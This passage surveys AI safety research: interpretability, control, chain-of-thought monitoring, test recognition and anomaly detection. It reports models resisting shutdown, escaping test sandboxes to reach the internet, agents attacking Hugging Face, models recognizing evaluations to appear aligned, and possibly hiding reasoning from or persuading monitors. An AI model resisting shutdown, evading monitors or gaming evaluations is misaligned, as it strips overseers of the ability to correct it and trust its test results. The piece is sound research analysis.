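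Anthropic's results were promising but partial. Its researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case they had found about 3% at most. They had also traced a few circuits, or chains of computation, by hand. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. The researchers expected a model to contain millions of such circuits.

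Anthropic also ran an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams looked for it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Nanda and his team, points out a weakness in a similar experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to give the model its hidden goal, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated document search. Nanda's team doubts that such a search would work in a real case.

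In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a response to Amodei published in May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. An advanced model takes up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to grasp might take up less than a kilobyte, under a billionth of the size. It would describe the general patterns but leave out the edge cases, where risks often arise.

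This is a good argument against trying to explain everything a model does, but a weaker one against looking for a single dangerous mechanism, which might be simple even if the rest of the model is not. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the orderly part of a model, though he says he can't be sure.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that handled one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies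 patterns of activity across many neurons. According to the article, they have used this method themselves, so they are not neutral judges.

### Nanda's doubts and the pragmatic turn

Nanda's criticism is harder to dismiss as rivalry, because he works on interpretability and once thought it was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post written in a personal capacity. He finds it plausible that a model's words are easier to fake than its internal computation. But he thinks people have judged behavioral tests strictly while overlooking equally serious problems with interpretability.

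One problem is that when researchers find no mechanism for deception, the model may be honest, or they may have missed one. Their tools overlook some features and misdescribe others, and a model also contains a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90% of a model, or 99.99%, before they could trust a negative result.

A reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations accounted for only about 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they covered. Pieces that make sense individually may also do something unexpected together.

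Nanda does not think that behavioral methods are sufficient alone either. He doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligent system, meaning safeguards with roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He still wants interpretability as one layer among several, because an imperfect method is useful if it catches cases that the others miss.

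Such a method is also difficult to test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can be reasonably confident are genuine, so they cannot check whether a detector would work on real cases. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people without such an explicit thought. The same difficulty affects mechanistic anomaly detection, which researchers have tested mostly on backdoors they planted.

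Nanda's team has given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now chooses tasks that it can measure on current models and that resemble a later safety problem. The team says it changed mainly because progress on reverse engineering was disappointing and because newer models had begun to show behavior worth studying directly, such as scheming and recognizing when they are being tested.

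The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to the decision. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first measuring how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations. Nanda says he did not learn much in the first half of the year. When the team switched to practical tasks, it found that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools such as probes worked better.

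EleutherAI made a similar judgment about mechanistic anomaly detection. Interpretability researchers could also use their skills on other research. Arb Research's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on the pragmatic approach, compared with at most 10 on heuristic explanations, the program that includes mechanistic anomaly detection.

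Google's model Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down while it worked on a math task, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it could not both finish the task and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. An anomaly detector might have flagged the resistance, but it could not have distinguished self-preservation from conflicting instructions. The explanation may not apply to other models, however, since Palisade, a research organization, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

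The team solved the Gemini case without looking at activations. It now thinks methods that look inside a model are not inherently more rigorous than methods that study its behavior, and that researchers should try the simplest method first.

Some researchers think this approach is too cautious. A commenter on the team's post argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries, but expects that too many people will choose it anyway because they enjoy it.

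### Control without trust

Interpretability researchers hope to find out whether a model is hostile, while developers who rely on AI control assume that it may be. Good safeguards should work even if a model has been pretending to cooperate since its release, but an anomaly detector would treat the pretense as normal.

*The Checklist* (2024), an essay by the head of a safety research group at Anthropic, suggests that progress on worst-case safety is easier to measure because experts can deliberately build misaligned models and see whether they get past the safeguards. The essay suggests that this work may therefore be as important as conventional alignment research, at least until AI reaches roughly human level.

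A researcher who works on control gave other reasons in a comment on Nanda's 2025 post. A developer might need to convince outsiders that a model is deceptive, and the researcher doubted that evidence from inside the model would persuade them. A developer might also want to use a model safely after learning that it was scheming. Interpretability does not obviously help with either task.

Another commenter explains why control depends mainly on what a model cannot do. Companies train their models to seem friendly, so a friendly answer is weak evidence of good intentions. But a model without internet access cannot publish a stolen file, whatever its intentions.

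But the developer must be right about what the model cannot do. In the 2026 incidents, models reached the internet from test environments that should have been cut off. A safeguard that works now may also fail against a more capable model. Tests by human experts establish only a lower limit on what an attacker can do, and a model that plans better than the experts might find an attack they missed.

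Control also runs into the false alarm problem that Axelsson described. *The Checklist* calls for classifiers that catch nearly every harmful case with a tolerable number of false alarms, and expects deliberate attempts to fool them to be a central difficulty. The essay also warns against alignment methods that need elaborate restrictions or constant expert monitoring, because a company could not release its models widely under those conditions. Heavy control measures could have the same drawback.

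### Reading what a model writes

Many control researchers and developers want another AI system to read a model's written reasoning. In his 2025 post, Nanda thought this was easier to use in practice than interpretability. He argued that a model probably has to write down intermediate steps when a task is at the limit of its abilities. A person may multiply two small numbers mentally but need paper for two large ones, and a model may likewise have to write out its steps to plan complicated sabotage.

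The control researcher who commented on the post thought that future models might reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read. The commenter's group had therefore mostly assumed in its control research that it would not be possible to monitor written reasoning.

Readable reasoning can also be misleading. Anthropic warns in its recommendations that language models may systematically misrepresent the reasoning behind their actions. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that models know things like "Someone's probably monitoring my chain of thought." A model that expects its reasoning to be read has a reason to leave out anything incriminating, although this does not prove that it does so.

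In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's reasoning monitors depend on models describing their plans openly, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face often did. If models write down less of their reasoning, developers will have to rely more on activations and records of actions, which anomaly detectors can also use.

### Evaluation and models that recognize tests

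Evaluation can find a danger before release, while a company can still delay a model or add safeguards. An anomaly detector running on a deployed model raises an alarm only when something is already happening. Evaluation can also measure a particular danger, such as whether a model helps people develop biological weapons. *The Checklist* calls for results clear enough to convince outsiders that a model needs stronger protection. An alarm that shows only that a model's behavior is unusual is unlikely to convince them.

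But a model may behave differently in a test than after deployment. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Mark Xu described a model that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training it never could, so researchers record no murders and may conclude that the model is safe. After deployment it finds an opportunity and takes it. Xu wanted mechanistic anomaly detection to provide some guarantee about situations the tests had not covered.

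Anthropic had a milder version of this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0% in the company's existing alignment tests. According to Nanda's team, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference while the model took the tests. If $a$ stands for the model's activations during a test, the altered activations are

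$$a'=a-(a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{real}})$$

For example, with two activations, the test prompt might produce (4, 1) and the real-user prompt (1, 1), a difference of (3, 0). Subtracting that difference from activations of (5, 2) gives (2, 2). After the change, the model showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time.

Nanda's team considers this a striking success for interpretability because the method was so simple. The team acknowledges that the subtracted direction might contain ideas related to misbehavior, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the behavior it seemed to reveal, but doesn't think this happened. It also considers current alignment tests highly contrived, so the 8% is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

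Other models have shown signs of recognizing tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, reported that the rate at which a model recognized tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

Recognition makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of the tests it does not recognize, recognizes a share $r$ of all tests, and always behaves well in those. The measured rate of misbehavior is

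$$(1-r)\,m$$

If $m$ is 10% and the model recognizes 20% of its tests, evaluators measure 8%. If it recognizes 95%, they measure 0.5%. They might conclude that the model had become much safer, although its behavior outside recognized tests had not changed.

More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to make. Nanda's team reports that models can detect text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing tests. In 2024, *The Checklist* had already called for developers to show that their evaluations would still work on models that can recognize them.

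Even a perfectly realistic test covers only the situations someone thought to include. Anthropic expects future systems to work in high-stakes settings under circumstances nobody can anticipate. In its recommendations, it asks what would justify releasing a model that could do great harm but generally avoids doing so in the laboratory, and it does not answer the question.

### Taste, money and language models

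Some explanations for the change in priorities come from outsiders, not the people who made the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that mechanistic interpretability attracts mathematically inclined researchers who like tidy explanations. They also say its popularity should depend on its results, not on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. They may be right about both influences, but their article has no funding figures or interviews to show how much either mattered.

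Fashion is another plausible reason. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, says mechanistic interpretability had generated enormous hype and grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. A field that grows this quickly can attract newcomers because it has more mentors and jobs. But the growth could also reflect real discoveries, so growth alone does not show why people joined.

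Some commercial motives are public. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries where customers need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. However, his main argument for the research is safety. Nanda's team denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and points out that people outside AI companies had recommended the same approach. DARPA's AI Forge program now also provides public money for research on interpretability, control and robustness.

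The move from image classifiers to language models probably hurt anomaly detection, but it can't be the whole explanation. According to Amodei, mechanistic interpretability also focused on image models from 2014 to 2020, and he and his colleagues began applying it to language models in 2021. Interpretability researchers then had new behavior to explain, whereas anomaly detection researchers found it harder to say what counted as unusual because the models' training data was so broad.

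Some researchers explicitly cite time pressure. Nanda's team thinks artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive within two to five years, so it particularly values work that could help by then. It also wants quick, objective feedback. That preference could have favored anomaly detection, since Jenner and colleagues recommended mechanistic anomaly detection in 2024 partly because its progress was easy to measure, but EleutherAI's subsequent results were poor.

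### The argument about unnamed dangers

Most of the alternatives, like probes, work best against dangers that someone has already identified. An evaluator chooses what to test, and experts who attack a system's safeguards can try only the attacks they think of. The main argument for anomaly detection is still that people won't anticipate every danger.

Researchers who put other methods first often accept this. Anthropic includes anomaly detection among its recommendations for control. *The Checklist* does not make it a separate goal, but expects safeguards to examine many conversations together, partly to find worrying behavior missing from the company's original list of threats. For example, one account asking how to reset a water pump's controller is ordinary, but forty new accounts asking about the same model of pump in one night may be worth investigating, even if no rule mentions pumps.

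Interpretability researchers also search for the unexpected. In his 2025 post, Nanda suggests using probes that need few resources as a first layer to detect known dangers, and more resource-intensive tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to look for anything surprising. His team credits such tools with discoveries that nobody had specifically looked for, including signs that models plan ahead. Their purpose overlaps with that of anomaly detection, but they do not need a set of normal cases for comparison, and a person usually has to study the results.

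In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers, Hendrycks says he distrusts any "airtight silver bullet" for alignment because the problem involves so many parts of society. He recommends combining several partial safeguards. Robustness makes systems less vulnerable to hazards, monitoring helps people find hazards early, and alignment makes the model itself less dangerous if the other safeguards fail.

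Hendrycks gives the example of a system rewarded for raising average speed. It may do what its designers want while it is small, then find a way to exploit the measure as it becomes more capable. Its behavior often becomes unusual when this happens, so an anomaly detector could flag it. He also suggests using detectors against people trying to steal a model.

How much a detector adds depends on which cases it catches. Let $A$ be the event that the existing monitors miss a harmful action and $B$ the event that the anomaly detector misses it. The chance that both miss it is

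$$P(A\cap B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$$

Suppose the monitors miss 10% of harmful actions and the detector misses 60%. If their mistakes are independent, 6% of harmful actions get past both, so even a poor detector catches 40% of what the monitors miss. But if the detector misses 95% of the actions that the monitors miss, the combined miss rate is 9.5%, and the company has gained little for the extra false alarms. Developers would need to measure the detector on the actions the monitors miss, since its average performance could be misleading.

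In the same talk, Hendrycks proposes that safety research should improve safety by more than general progress in models would have anyway, a standard that much anomaly detection research would fail. He gives the example of a researcher who trains a model on ten times as much data, sees its anomaly detection score rise and wrongly claims a safety advance. Much of the apparent progress on open-set benchmarks that Vaze and colleagues examined was of this kind. Developers could still use a detector that improves in this way, but the improvement would not be a strong reason to fund research on detectors.

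A language model used as a monitor can also flag something that isn't on a predefined list. But it may share blind spots with the agent it monitors, and the agent can try to persuade it not to raise an alarm, which wouldn't work on a statistical detector.

Anomaly detection is also hard to test because it is meant to catch dangers that nobody has thought of, and researchers have no examples of those. They can approximate such a danger by holding back recent data. A developer could fit a detector only to records from before a failure such as OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, choose its threshold without looking at later data, and then count the false alarms it raises before it finds the agents.
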